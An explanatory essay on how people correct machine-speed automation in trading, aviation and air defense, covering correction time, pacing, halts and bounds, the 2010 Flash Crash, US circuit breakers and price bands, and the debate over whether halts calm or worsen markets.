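# Human correction of machine-speed systems in trading, aviation and air defense

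## What can people do about a machine that acts faster than they can review it?

Stock exchanges, airliners and air defense batteries have depended for decades on automation, the use of machines to observe, decide or act in place of people. In all three, some machine actions happen too quickly for anyone to check them one by one. A trading program sends an order, a flight computer moves a control surface, or a missile battery's computer labels a radar track as hostile, and the people in charge find out with little or no time to respond. They can still correct the machine, but mostly through measures they set up beforehand: devices that slow it, triggers and switches that stop it, and limits on what it may do.

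On most days, automated systems need no correction. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, acknowledges that autopilots have made flying safer. But automated systems are still brittle. They do exactly what their programs prescribe, so they may fail badly in situations their designers did not foresee. A person in such a situation may stop and reconsider, while the machine continues at its usual speed until something stops it.

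### Three time scales

Trading is the fastest of the three fields by a wide margin. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses nine weeks of messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange, time-stamped to the microsecond (a millionth of a second), to identify races, in which several firms' computers try to act on the same price change at once. The winner's most common lead over the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the average stock in the FTSE 100 index of large British companies had about one race a minute.

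A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to see that her king is in checkmate. In many activities, people need at least about one second to notice a cue and physically react. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) compared those times with movements in US stock prices from 2006 to 2011. They found 18,520 moves, some lasting 25 milliseconds, in which a price ticked at least ten times in one direction and changed by more than 0.8 percent in under 1.5 seconds.

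Such moves still occur. Using nearly the same definition, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, counted 526 in 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in a similar set in 2021. Part of the rise comes from one airline's stock, which had 444 of the 2021 events on a single day. The evidence suggests that these moves happen when standing orders briefly run short. Human traders can also cause such shortages by canceling their orders, so machines are not necessarily responsible. Whatever the cause, the move is usually over before a person could intervene.

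Pilots may have only seconds or minutes to respond. The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice in 2018 and 2019, had software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. On the first of the accident flights, one such movement lasted ten seconds, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. If the pilots countered it with their trim switches and the software still detected too steep an angle, it moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. The crew of Air France 447, an Airbus that fell into the Atlantic in 2009, had longer. The accident sequence lasted a little under four and a half minutes, from 2:10:05 to 2:14:28, according to AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), a news account of the French investigators'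 findings.

The crew of a missile battery can have about one minute to decide whether to fire. A US Patriot crew had that long in March 2003, when the battery mistook a British Tornado for an incoming missile and shot it down, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). A minute is much longer than a trading race, but the crew had to spend it on a single decision, and operators can abort a Patriot missile after launch only during its short flight.

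### Correction time and harm

Correction time is the time from a machine's first wrong action until people have stopped or changed the machine. In that time, people have to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and do it. The reaction times of chess grandmasters cover little more than the first step.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army primer on air defense, uses a related idea from psychology, situation awareness, which it takes from the researcher Mica Endsley. Situation awareness consists of perceiving what is going on, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. Perceiving corresponds to noticing, comprehending corresponds to understanding, and a sound decision depends on the projection. Stopping the machine adds further delays, for example when a communications link is slow or a control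 does not do what its user expects.

Understanding what has gone wrong is often the longest part of correcting it. The pilots of Air France 447 identified the loss of their airspeed readings within eleven seconds, by Scharre's account, but they never diagnosed the stall (the loss of lift) that followed. In trading, where a fault takes effect in microseconds, the broker Knight Capital needed about 45 minutes in 2012 to stop its own orders. Designers can be too optimistic about how quickly people will respond. Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted stabilizer movement and counter it immediately, but the NTSB found that the crews on both accident flights, and on an earlier flight with the same fault, did not respond as assumed.

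How much does a slow correction cost? Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the damage an autonomous system could do before a human operator can correct it. It depends on how dangerous the task and its surroundings are, how fast the system acts, and how much time passes between failure and correction. Scharre lists these factors without a formula. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

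harm before the stop ≈ rate of harmful action × correction time

The harm is roughly *h* × *r* × *T*, where *h* is the average harm of one wrong action, *r* is the number of wrong actions per second and *T* is the correction time in seconds. Scharre's list also includes magazine depth, the total ammunition a weapon carries. A weapon with *N* rounds can fire at most *N* times, however long correction takes, so the number of wrong actions is *r* × *T* or *N*, whichever is smaller. Identical machines tend to share software flaws, and if *k* of them fail together, the total harm is *k* times as large.

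This is a rough guide because it assumes that wrong actions come at a steady rate and do about equal harm. In a market, one program's bad orders can set off other programs, so the damage may grow faster than the number of bad orders. With a missile battery, a single wrong launch may do all the harm, so a short correction time after the launch helps little unless the crew can still abort the missile in flight.

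### Pacing, halting and bounding

Changing the machine can prevent many more wrong actions than training people to correct it faster. Suppose a machine takes 50 actions a second, a fault makes every one of them wrong, and people need 240 seconds to notice the fault, understand it, decide what to do and stop the machine. By then it has taken 12,000 wrong actions. Training that halved the correction time would be a considerable achievement, but the machine would still take 6,000 wrong actions.

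| Arrangement | Wrong actions per second | Seconds until the machine stops | Wrong actions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 50 | 240 | 12,000 |
| Pacing to one action a second | 1 | 240 | 240 |
| Automatic halt after two seconds | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Cap of 500 actions | 50 | 10 | 500 |

Pacing means slowing the machine's actions, for example with a delay or a rate limit. It reduces *r* and leaves people as much time as they had before. But it always slows correct actions too, which is a drawback because the machine was probably bought for its speed.

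Halting means stopping a machine that is already acting, by an automatic trigger or a human command. Only the automatic trigger gets the stop down to two seconds, because a human command has to wait until someone notices the problem, understands it and decides to act. But the trigger works only if the fault changes the quantity it measures. Otherwise the machine keeps going and the count climbs back toward 12,000. Halting also requires a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain after a stop without causing further harm, and not every system has one.

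People can bound a machine by fixing in advance what it may do, how much and where, so that no one has to intervene in time. A weapon's supply of ammunition (its magazine depth) is a bound of this kind, although armies do not choose it for that purpose. The limit is hard to set. If a machine takes 50 actions a second, a cap of 500 would stop it after ten seconds whether or not it was faulty, so a useful bound has to limit something that normal work seldom uses up.

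The methods also combine. A machine that runs at one action a second and halts itself after two seconds gets through two wrong actions.

### In the loop and on the loop

Designers must also decide what role a person plays in the control loop, the cycle in which a system senses its surroundings, decides, acts and senses again. With a person in the loop, the machine acts only after that person authorizes the action, whereas with a person on the loop, it acts unless the person intervenes. Engineers also call the second arrangement supervisory control. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), which draws on the author's more than 35 years as an Army psychologist working with air defense systems, describes both arrangements in the Patriot system. An operator must authorize each engagement in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode Patriot fires unless an operator halts the engagement.

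Hawley and colleagues reproduce the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator entirely. At level five, the computer carries out its own suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, the operator has a limited time to veto the action. At level seven, the computer acts first and reports afterwards. A veto is useful only if the operator has enough time to notice the planned action, understand it and decide whether to stop it.

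Putting a person in the loop is a severe form of pacing. Even if each approval took only one second, the time of a bare reaction, the invented machine would slow from 50 actions a second to one, and the person would have time to press a button but hardly to judge anything. Scharre adds that the person must have enough information to make a real decision, because otherwise the approval is a formality. For some tasks, human approval is not possible at all. Hawley writes that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and allows too little time for people to take part directly.

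When a person is on the loop, the machine runs at full speed, and any harm can continue until the person corrects it. The value of this arrangement therefore depends on both the machine's speed and the person's correction time. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car with a steering wheel and a brake for its occupant. These controls are a real safeguard in a slow car with an attentive occupant, but they give "merely the illusion of control" in dense highway traffic when the occupant is not paying attention.

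### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives what are still the standard reasons to doubt that the supervisor can do the job. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. In the five-page paper, she argues from other researchers' studies and reports no experiment of her own.

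The argument begins with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody may have thought much about. These tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

The skill needed to take over from a machine decays without use. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may have lost that skill, and may set the process swinging back and forth when trying to steady it. Knowledge also fades, because people readily recall only what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators in manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over from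 a machine at once has to act on minimal information. Because something has already gone wrong by then, the out-of-practice operator needs more skill than usual.

Watching is no easier, because experiments going back to 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can watch instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge's more serious objection is that when a computer decides faster than a person, on more factors and by more exact criteria, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. In an early argument for pacing, Bainbridge concluded that if people are to check the details, the computer must decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if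 that makes it less efficient.

The loss of manual skill matters a great deal to pilots, who may have to fly the aircraft by hand at a minute's notice. It matters less in trading, because no trader could ever place orders in microseconds. The main problem there is that people cannot check the machine's decisions in real time. Bainbridge proposed remedies for lost skill, such as a short period of hands-on control in every shift or practice on a simulator. But no one can simulate an unforeseen fault, and the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because they give their operators the least practice.

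Later research named two of the effects. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Hawley and colleagues, citing the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, write that people who rely on automated decisions pay less attention to information that contradicts those decisions. This bias makes people take longer to notice a fault, and sometimes they never do. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who only monitor a process are slower to notice faults, and worse at taking over, than people who run it. Hawley connects this problem with a general's complaint that Patriot duty is almost 24 hours of boredom followed by "one minute of panic" while the crew scrambles to work out what is happening.

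Bainbridge argues that the right response depends on how much time a failure leaves. If the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is enough. If there is somewhat less time, responses that operators have practiced until they are automatic may give them a little more. A failure that develops within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response, however much it costs, and if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Where shutting down is simple and does little harm, the system should do it automatically. An aircraft in flight does not meet that condition, because its crew has to stabilize it and keep flying. A stock market comes much closer, since trading can pause for a few minutes and everyone still owns the same shares.

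## How do exchanges halt trading when prices move too fast?

Stock exchanges have built automatic halts into their systems. A halt interrupts the matching of buyers' and sellers' orders. For each stock, the exchange's computers keep an order book, a list of standing buy and sell orders, each with a price and a quantity. The highest price anyone will pay is the best bid, and the lowest price anyone will accept is the best offer. Someone who wants to trade immediately sends a market order, which takes the best price in the book, then the next best, and so on until it has traded the full quantity.

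Liquidity is the amount people can trade without moving the price much. If the order book is full, a large sale barely changes the price, but if it is nearly empty, the same sale can push the price down several percent. A stop-loss order, which turns into a market order to sell when the price drops to a stated level, can make such a fall worse. One fall can therefore automatically trigger sales that cause another.

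### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US stock indexes fell 5 to 6 percent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and their staffs published the final account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the report's summary. The fall began on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

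By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, worries about Greek debt had helped push the Dow Jones Industrial Average down about 2.5 percent. Standing orders to buy the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The company set the program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

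The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, and other intermediaries. High-frequency traders rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 they had accumulated. The E-mini fell about 3 percent in those four minutes. Other firms bought the cheaper futures and sold shares to offset them, which spread the fall to the stock market.

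With few outside buyers left, the high-frequency traders began trading contracts back and forth with each other. In the 15 seconds up to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all trading, yet added only about 200 to their holdings. The sell program set its pace at 9 percent of trading volume, so this trading alone raised its target by about 2,400 contracts a minute. Real demand had almost vanished, with standing buy orders worth about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. The price dropped another 1.7 percent in those 15 seconds.

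### A five-second pause

At 2:45:28, CME's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, after a fall too fast for anyone to follow. CME testified to the Senate Banking Committee that the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of 1,100 contracts. According to CME Group, the exchange's owner, the last 6 of those points went in 5 milliseconds, when stop orders triggered the sale of about 400 contracts.

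CME's mechanism is called Stop Logic. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), it checks whether the latest price would trigger stop-loss orders that would move the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 points in either direction. If so, it pauses the market before those orders can execute. These pauses were fairly routine, occurring 77 times across various futures contracts in 2010.

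According to the Institute for Financial Markets, participants could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could take place. Selling pressure eased and buyers came back. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

A person can react within five seconds but can hardly work out what is wrong in that time, so programs probably placed most of the new orders. No one at CME had to understand the crash to stop it, although the regulators' staffs needed almost five months to publish their explanation. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses in all markets. The company had an obvious interest in praising its own device, and one episode is not enough to tell whether the price would have turned without it.

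### Separate pauses in the stock market

Stocks had no such common pause. Many trading firms had built pauses into their own programs so that people could assess the market after a sharp move, and these pauses were triggered at about the same time. People at each firm had to consider whether the price data were wrong, whether the firm was near its risk limits and whether its systems could handle the volume. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

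Any one firm could sensibly withdraw, but the order books emptied when many withdrew together. Some firms went back to manual trading but could follow only a subset of their stocks, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Market orders, including many stop-loss orders from small investors, were then matched with stub quotes. These are placeholder prices, as low as a penny or as high as $100,000, that market makers (firms required to quote both a buying and a selling price) post when they do not want to trade.

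By about 3:00, most prices were back to normal, after people had checked their data and systems. Over 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price, but more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in individual stocks that moved too sharply, while other exchanges traded as usual. Some people told the investigators that this made the fall worse, because orders were sent to other exchanges, where there were even fewer buyers. Others thought the delay had attracted buyers and reduced the fall. The preliminary report did not settle the question, but the disagreement shows why later rules apply to all exchanges at once.

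### The dispute over the causes

The final report begins its account with the mutual fund company's sell program, but critics have questioned how much of the market's fall one seller could have caused. Between 2:32 and 2:45 the program sold about 35,000 contracts, while all the fundamental sellers (investors trading to change their longer-term holdings) together sold more than 80,000 net. The program then sold the other 40,000 or so by about 2:51, at more than twice its earlier pace, while the price was rising rapidly. The faster selling didn't hold the price down, probably because buyers had returned. The program did much more damage in a thin market than it could have done in a normal one.

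Economists also disagree about the high-frequency traders. Some argue that they deepened the fall by first buying from the fundamental sellers and then competing with them for the few remaining buyers. Others point out that their net selling was small and that they traded many contracts while holding few every day. I think these views are compatible, because firms can behave as usual and still make an unusually thin market worse. In 2015, US authorities added another possible cause when they charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large E-mini sell orders that day without intending to trade on them.

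### Market-wide circuit breakers

The United States already had circuit breakers for the whole stock market in 2010, but the crash did not set them off. They used falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent in the Dow, according to the SEC, and exchanges replaced them in April 2013. The current rules, set out in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, compare the S&P 500 with its closing level on the previous day:

- A fall of 7 percent (Level 1) before 3:25 p.m. halts all stock trading for 15 minutes.
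- A fall of 13 percent (Level 2) before 3:25 p.m. halts it for another 15 minutes.
- A fall of 20 percent (Level 3) at any time of the trading day closes the market until the next trading day.

Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day. If the index falls 7 percent and then falls further after trading resumes, the next halt comes at 13 percent below the previous close, according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). On May 6, 2010, the main indexes were already down more than 4 percent when they fell another 5 to 6 percent, so a 7 percent trigger would probably have halted trading that afternoon.

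Stock-index futures halt at the same three levels as the stock market. According to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*, the first two halts last 10 minutes each. CME also has a faster safeguard, velocity logic, which suspends a futures market if the price moves too far within a very short time. The stock market's circuit breakers depend only on how far the index has fallen since the previous day, so a five-hour decline can trigger them just as a five-minute decline can.

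The thresholds of 7, 13 and 20 percent remain in force in 2026. Exchanges rehearse the halts together each year, and MIAX's *Market Wide Circuit Breaker Testing and Member Designation Standards* (2026) requires certain MIAX members to take part in the 2026 test.

### Limit Up-Limit Down

An index can hold steady while one company's shares collapse. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in an individual stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. The pause came only after the price had moved, so some bad trades could still go through. The present system, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which the SEC approved as a trial in 2012, prevents trades outside a moving band of prices. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the method.

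The system first calculates a reference price, the average price of eligible trades over the previous five minutes. It replaces the reference price in use only when the new average differs by at least 1 percent. Then it sets the band around the reference price *R* with a percentage *p*:

lower limit = *R* × (1 − *p*)

upper limit = *R* × (1 + *p*)

Tier 1 covers the S&P 500, the Russell 1000 and some exchange-traded products, and Tier 2 covers nearly everything else. For stocks above $3, the band percentage *p* is 5 percent in Tier 1 and 10 percent in Tier 2. Cheaper stocks have wider bands. In the last 25 minutes of the day, the percentage doubles for all Tier 1 stocks and for the cheapest Tier 2 stocks.

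At midday, a Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $100 can trade between $95 and $105. If a faulty program sells so heavily that the best offer drops to $95, the stock enters a limit state for up to 15 seconds, during which it can still trade at $95 or higher. The limit state ends if buyers take all the shares offered at $95 or the sellers cancel those orders. If neither happens in time, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading everywhere for five minutes and then reopens it with an auction, which collects orders and matches them at a single price. A stop-loss order that would have sold at a penny in 2010 now cannot sell below $95.

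The band catches sudden moves much better than gradual ones. Suppose the same stock falls steadily by $1 a minute, with trades spread evenly over time. Its five-minute average is about $2.50 above the current price, and the reference price may lag by roughly another dollar because of the 1 percent rule. The stock stays about $3.50 below its reference price, so it never reaches the limit even though it loses $20 in 20 minutes. On these assumptions, it would have to fall by about $1.60 a minute to enter a limit state. The exchanges allow gradual declines deliberately, because a price may fall for good reasons.

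Most limit states end without a pause. In 2025 the Operating Committee counted 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about one pause for every nine limit states. Fifteen seconds is a long time for trading programs, and new orders or cancellations usually end the limit state within that time. The remaining cases lead to a five-minute pause, which gives people a realistic chance to find out what is happening.

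### Canceling trades afterwards

Exchanges can also cancel some trades that machines have already made. After the market closed on May 6, 2010, officials from the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60 percent above or below the last price at or before 2:40. They canceled more than 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities (an early SEC count was 286 securities). About 70 percent of the securities were exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like stocks and usually track an index.

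The officials chose the 60 percent cutoff after the trades. Someone who had sold a $100 share for $39 got it back, while someone who had sold for $41 did not. Cancellation can also hurt a firm that did nothing wrong. If the firm buys shares at a very low price and sells them at a normal one, and an exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm still owes shares it no longer has. The risk of later cancellation was one reason traders withdrew during the crash, and their withdrawal made the market worse.

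The SEC approved clearer standards for canceling trades in September 2010. Price bands have since made most cancellations unnecessary, and an exchange's filing in the Federal Register (2022) proposed to make the trial rules permanent and limit daytime reviews. Under the rule text published by the SEC, an exchange can still review a daytime trade if the stock has no price band, if the bands were unavailable at the time, or if a fault in the exchange's own systems let the trade through outside the band.

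### What people still decide

During the day, computers halt trading automatically, but people have more say over how it restarts. After a market-wide halt, firms known as designated market makers reopen the stocks listed on the NYSE. They can do this electronically, or by hand if conditions call for human judgment. Reopening by hand may make the halt last longer than 15 minutes. Two related exchanges, NYSE Arca and NYSE American, use software to reopen trading. If the software cannot find a price within set limits, it widens the limits and tries again five minutes later.

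People also handle cases that the rules cannot settle in advance. A notice from TXSE (2026), a Texas exchange, lets an officer replace an erroneous reference price in certain reviews if that price clearly deviated from the security's theoretical value. Under Limit Up-Limit Down, an exchange must pause a stock that stays in a limit state for 15 seconds, but it may choose whether to pause one in a straddle state. A stock is in a straddle state when its best bid is below the price band or its best offer is above it, while the other quote is inside. There were more than a million straddle states in 2025, over 4,000 per trading day, so officials can hardly have considered each one.

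### Overnight trading from December 2026

People will have more to decide when trading extends into the night, because neither of the daytime safeguards applies then. Five US exchanges, including Nasdaq and NYSE Arca, plan to begin trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, on December 6, 2026, according to Mint's *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, and more*. The main NYSE will keep its present hours. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) notes that the market-wide breakers count only declines during regular trading hours, and the ordinary price bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m.

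The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) therefore adds temporary bands for the hours from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. These start from two prices, the official close and the last standard-sized sale as of 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20 percent below the lower of the two, and the upper limit is 20 percent above the higher. For a Tier 1 stock that closed at $100 and last traded at $104 in the evening, the rules compare as follows:

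| | Regular hours, with a reference price of $100 | Overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted prices | $95.00 to $105.00 | $80.00 to $124.80 |
| Movement of the band | Follows the five-minute average | Fixed for the night |
| Price stuck at a limit | Automatic pause after 15 seconds | No automatic pause, but the listing exchange may declare a halt |
| Restart | Auction after five minutes | No restart before 4:00 a.m. |

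The exchanges explain in the LULD Plan's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026) that a pause is useful if enough traders are present to set a sensible price when it ends, and that they do not expect enough at night. The Straits Times' *US stock markets to extend trading to overnight hours* (2026) reports that overnight trading made up just 0.8 percent of the total in the second quarter of 2026. At night, the market will therefore rely mainly on bounding prices, and people will decide when to halt trading. By contrast, CME already pauses stock-index futures automatically for two minutes if they move more than 3.5 percent within an hour overnight.

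The exchanges used data from an existing overnight trading venue to estimate that the wide bands would affect less than 0.1 percent of volume. That venue already rejected orders outside its own 20 percent band, so the exchanges based the estimate on trades that came close to that limit. They plan to study the first months of overnight trading and propose a second version, probably with bands that move during the night, in time for the fourth quarter of 2027.

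## Do halts and deliberate delays make markets safer?

A trading halt gives buyers time to return, but it also prevents people from selling until trading resumes. Sellers who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, which may make the price fall faster than it would have without the rule. Economists cannot rerun a trading day without the halt, so they have to rely on models and comparisons with other days.

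### China's circuit breaker of January 2016

China's first market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. A move of 5 percent in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 percent closed the market for the day. On January 4, the first day, the index was down 5 percent at 1:12 p.m. and the market closed at 1:33, according to SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* The halt took up 15 of those 21 minutes. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) describes investors rushing to sell before the full-day closure left them unable to, as volume reached its highest of the day.

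On January 7, trading first halted at about 9:42 a.m., and the market closed for the day at about 10:00, half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that night. Its spokesman, Deng Ge, said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but that its negative effects had outweighed its positive ones, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

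Shanghai's main index rose about 2 percent the next day, but it lost more than a fifth of its value over January. The breaker probably sped up selling on two days of a decline that had other causes.

The United States had made a similar mistake in 1997, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). On October 27 of that year, a 350-point fall in the Dow, about 4.5 percent, halted trading in US stocks for 30 minutes. The Dow lost another 200 points within 24 minutes of reopening, which triggered a second halt and closed the market for the day. SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were much too low. Many in the industry also thought that the narrow gap between them and the prospect of an early close might have added to the selling.

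### The magnet effect

Economists call this problem the magnet effect. A price near a threshold is more likely to reach it because the threshold exists. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives the effect from a mathematical model in which optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy more shares.

Borrowing makes a halt dangerous. An investor with $100 who borrows another $100 can hold $200 of shares, but loses everything if they fall by half. While the market is open, the investor can sell as prices fall and repay the loan. Selling is impossible during a halt, so the investor has to repay before it begins. More cautious investors then have to take the shares, which they will do only at a lower price. Everyone in the model knows this, so the price starts to reflect the halt before it happens. As the price nears the threshold that triggers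 a halt, the halt becomes more likely and each piece of bad news lowers the price by more.

In the model, volatility (the size of price movements) therefore rises steeply near the threshold, and trading surges. In an earlier version, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), the breaker tends to lower the stock price and makes its own triggering more likely.

A simpler calculation shows how much volatility matters. Suppose the price moves at random, with no tendency up or down. If the threshold is a distance *d* below the current price, and *s* is the standard deviation of the price change over the next ten minutes, then

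probability of a halt within ten minutes = 2 × Φ(−*d*/*s*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *d* at 1 percent and *s* at 0.5 percent, the probability is about 5 percent. If nervous selling doubles *s* to 1 percent, it rises to about 32 percent.

Chen and colleagues also tested the model against market data and say the data support it. In a 2023 abstract of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), they say that a breaker can help or hurt investors overall, depending on how much of their trading serves to share risk and how much is irrational speculation. Another model, in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, also produces a magnet effect, but the effect is weaker when a level of volatility triggers the breaker instead of a price.

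### The four US halts of March 2020

The present US circuit breaker first halted the market in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The S&P 500 reached the 7 percent threshold on four days that month. The changes below are from the previous day's close.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point after the halt | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
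| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

At the SEC's request, a working group of the exchanges and FINRA reviewed the halts. It found that more than 9,000 securities stopped trading in time on each day, and that every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Quoted prices were unusually volatile on all four days, but their volatility soon fell to about the level of other days that spring.

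CME did not receive the automatic halt message, so its staff still had to listen to a conference call and halt stock-index futures by hand, which took about a minute each time. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in total during those delays, and CME let the trades stand.

The Working Group found no magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent. The index did not stop at 7 percent but kept falling after every halt. On March 16 it stopped short of 13 percent, and on March 11 it fell 6.07 percent before turning back. This is some evidence against a strong pull, since prices that the breaker had pushed too low should have rebounded when trading resumed. But the evidence covers only five days and does not measure whether selling sped up just before 7 percent, as the model predicts. The reviewers also had a stake in the result, because the exchanges run the breaker and their advisers came from large trading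 and investment firms.

Other studies of the same halts have mixed results. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group. It found that just after reopening, volatility was higher and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, but trading volume rose and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found that on average selling pressure eased and returns steadied after the halts, according to DerivSource.

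Defenders of circuit breakers can accept that the magnet effect exists and still want a halt. In some market falls, people sell because they expect others to sell, which *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares to a bank run. A halt can interrupt such a run, although Bongaerts and colleagues call breakers "ill-understood and understudied". The presidential task force on the 1987 crash had earlier argued that a collapsing market stops anyway when systems fail and buyers disappear, so it is better to plan the stop. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading firms withdrew without coordinating, which fits that argument.

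Whether a halt helps depends largely on why the price is falling. In 2010 buyers were missing for a few minutes, and CME's five-second pause gave them time to return. In March 2020 investors were learning that much of the economy would close, and no pause could change that. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the magnet model, asked in an MIT Sloan article whether the market needed to be paused so often during such a major shock.

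### August 24, 2015

Pausing securities one at a time can cause a different problem, because traders use the price of one security to work out the price of another. If shares of an exchange-traded fund (ETF) become cheaper than the stocks it holds, large financial firms buy the shares and sell the stocks, which brings the prices back together. To do that, they need to know what the stocks are worth.

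Halts and delays often did not make markets safer on the morning of August 24, 2015. US stocks opened sharply lower, and many NYSE stocks opened late because staff handled part of the process by hand. By 9:35, the NYSE had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies, according to the summary of an SEC staff study reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Trading in individual securities then paused 1,278 times, and 1,058 of those pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Global X, a fund company, says firms trading the funds were "largely flying blind". Many widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or stopped bidding, while orders piled up during the pauses.

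Missing prices explain only part of what happened on August 24, 2015. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, reports that the QQQ fund, which tracks the Nasdaq-100 index, fell about as far below the value of its holdings as a large S&P 500 fund did, even though QQQ holds no NYSE stocks. Two SEC economists, Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, traced the pauses to a rush of trading and a shortage of standing orders. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. About 60 percent of the day's pauses came while prices were rising, which means that many pauses delayed the recovery.

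The market-wide breaker, which relies on the official S&P 500 index, did not trigger. The index used Friday's closing price, by then three days old, for any NYSE stock that had not yet opened there, and it showed a fall of only 5.2 percent. The largest fund that tracks the index was down 7.8 percent at its lowest.

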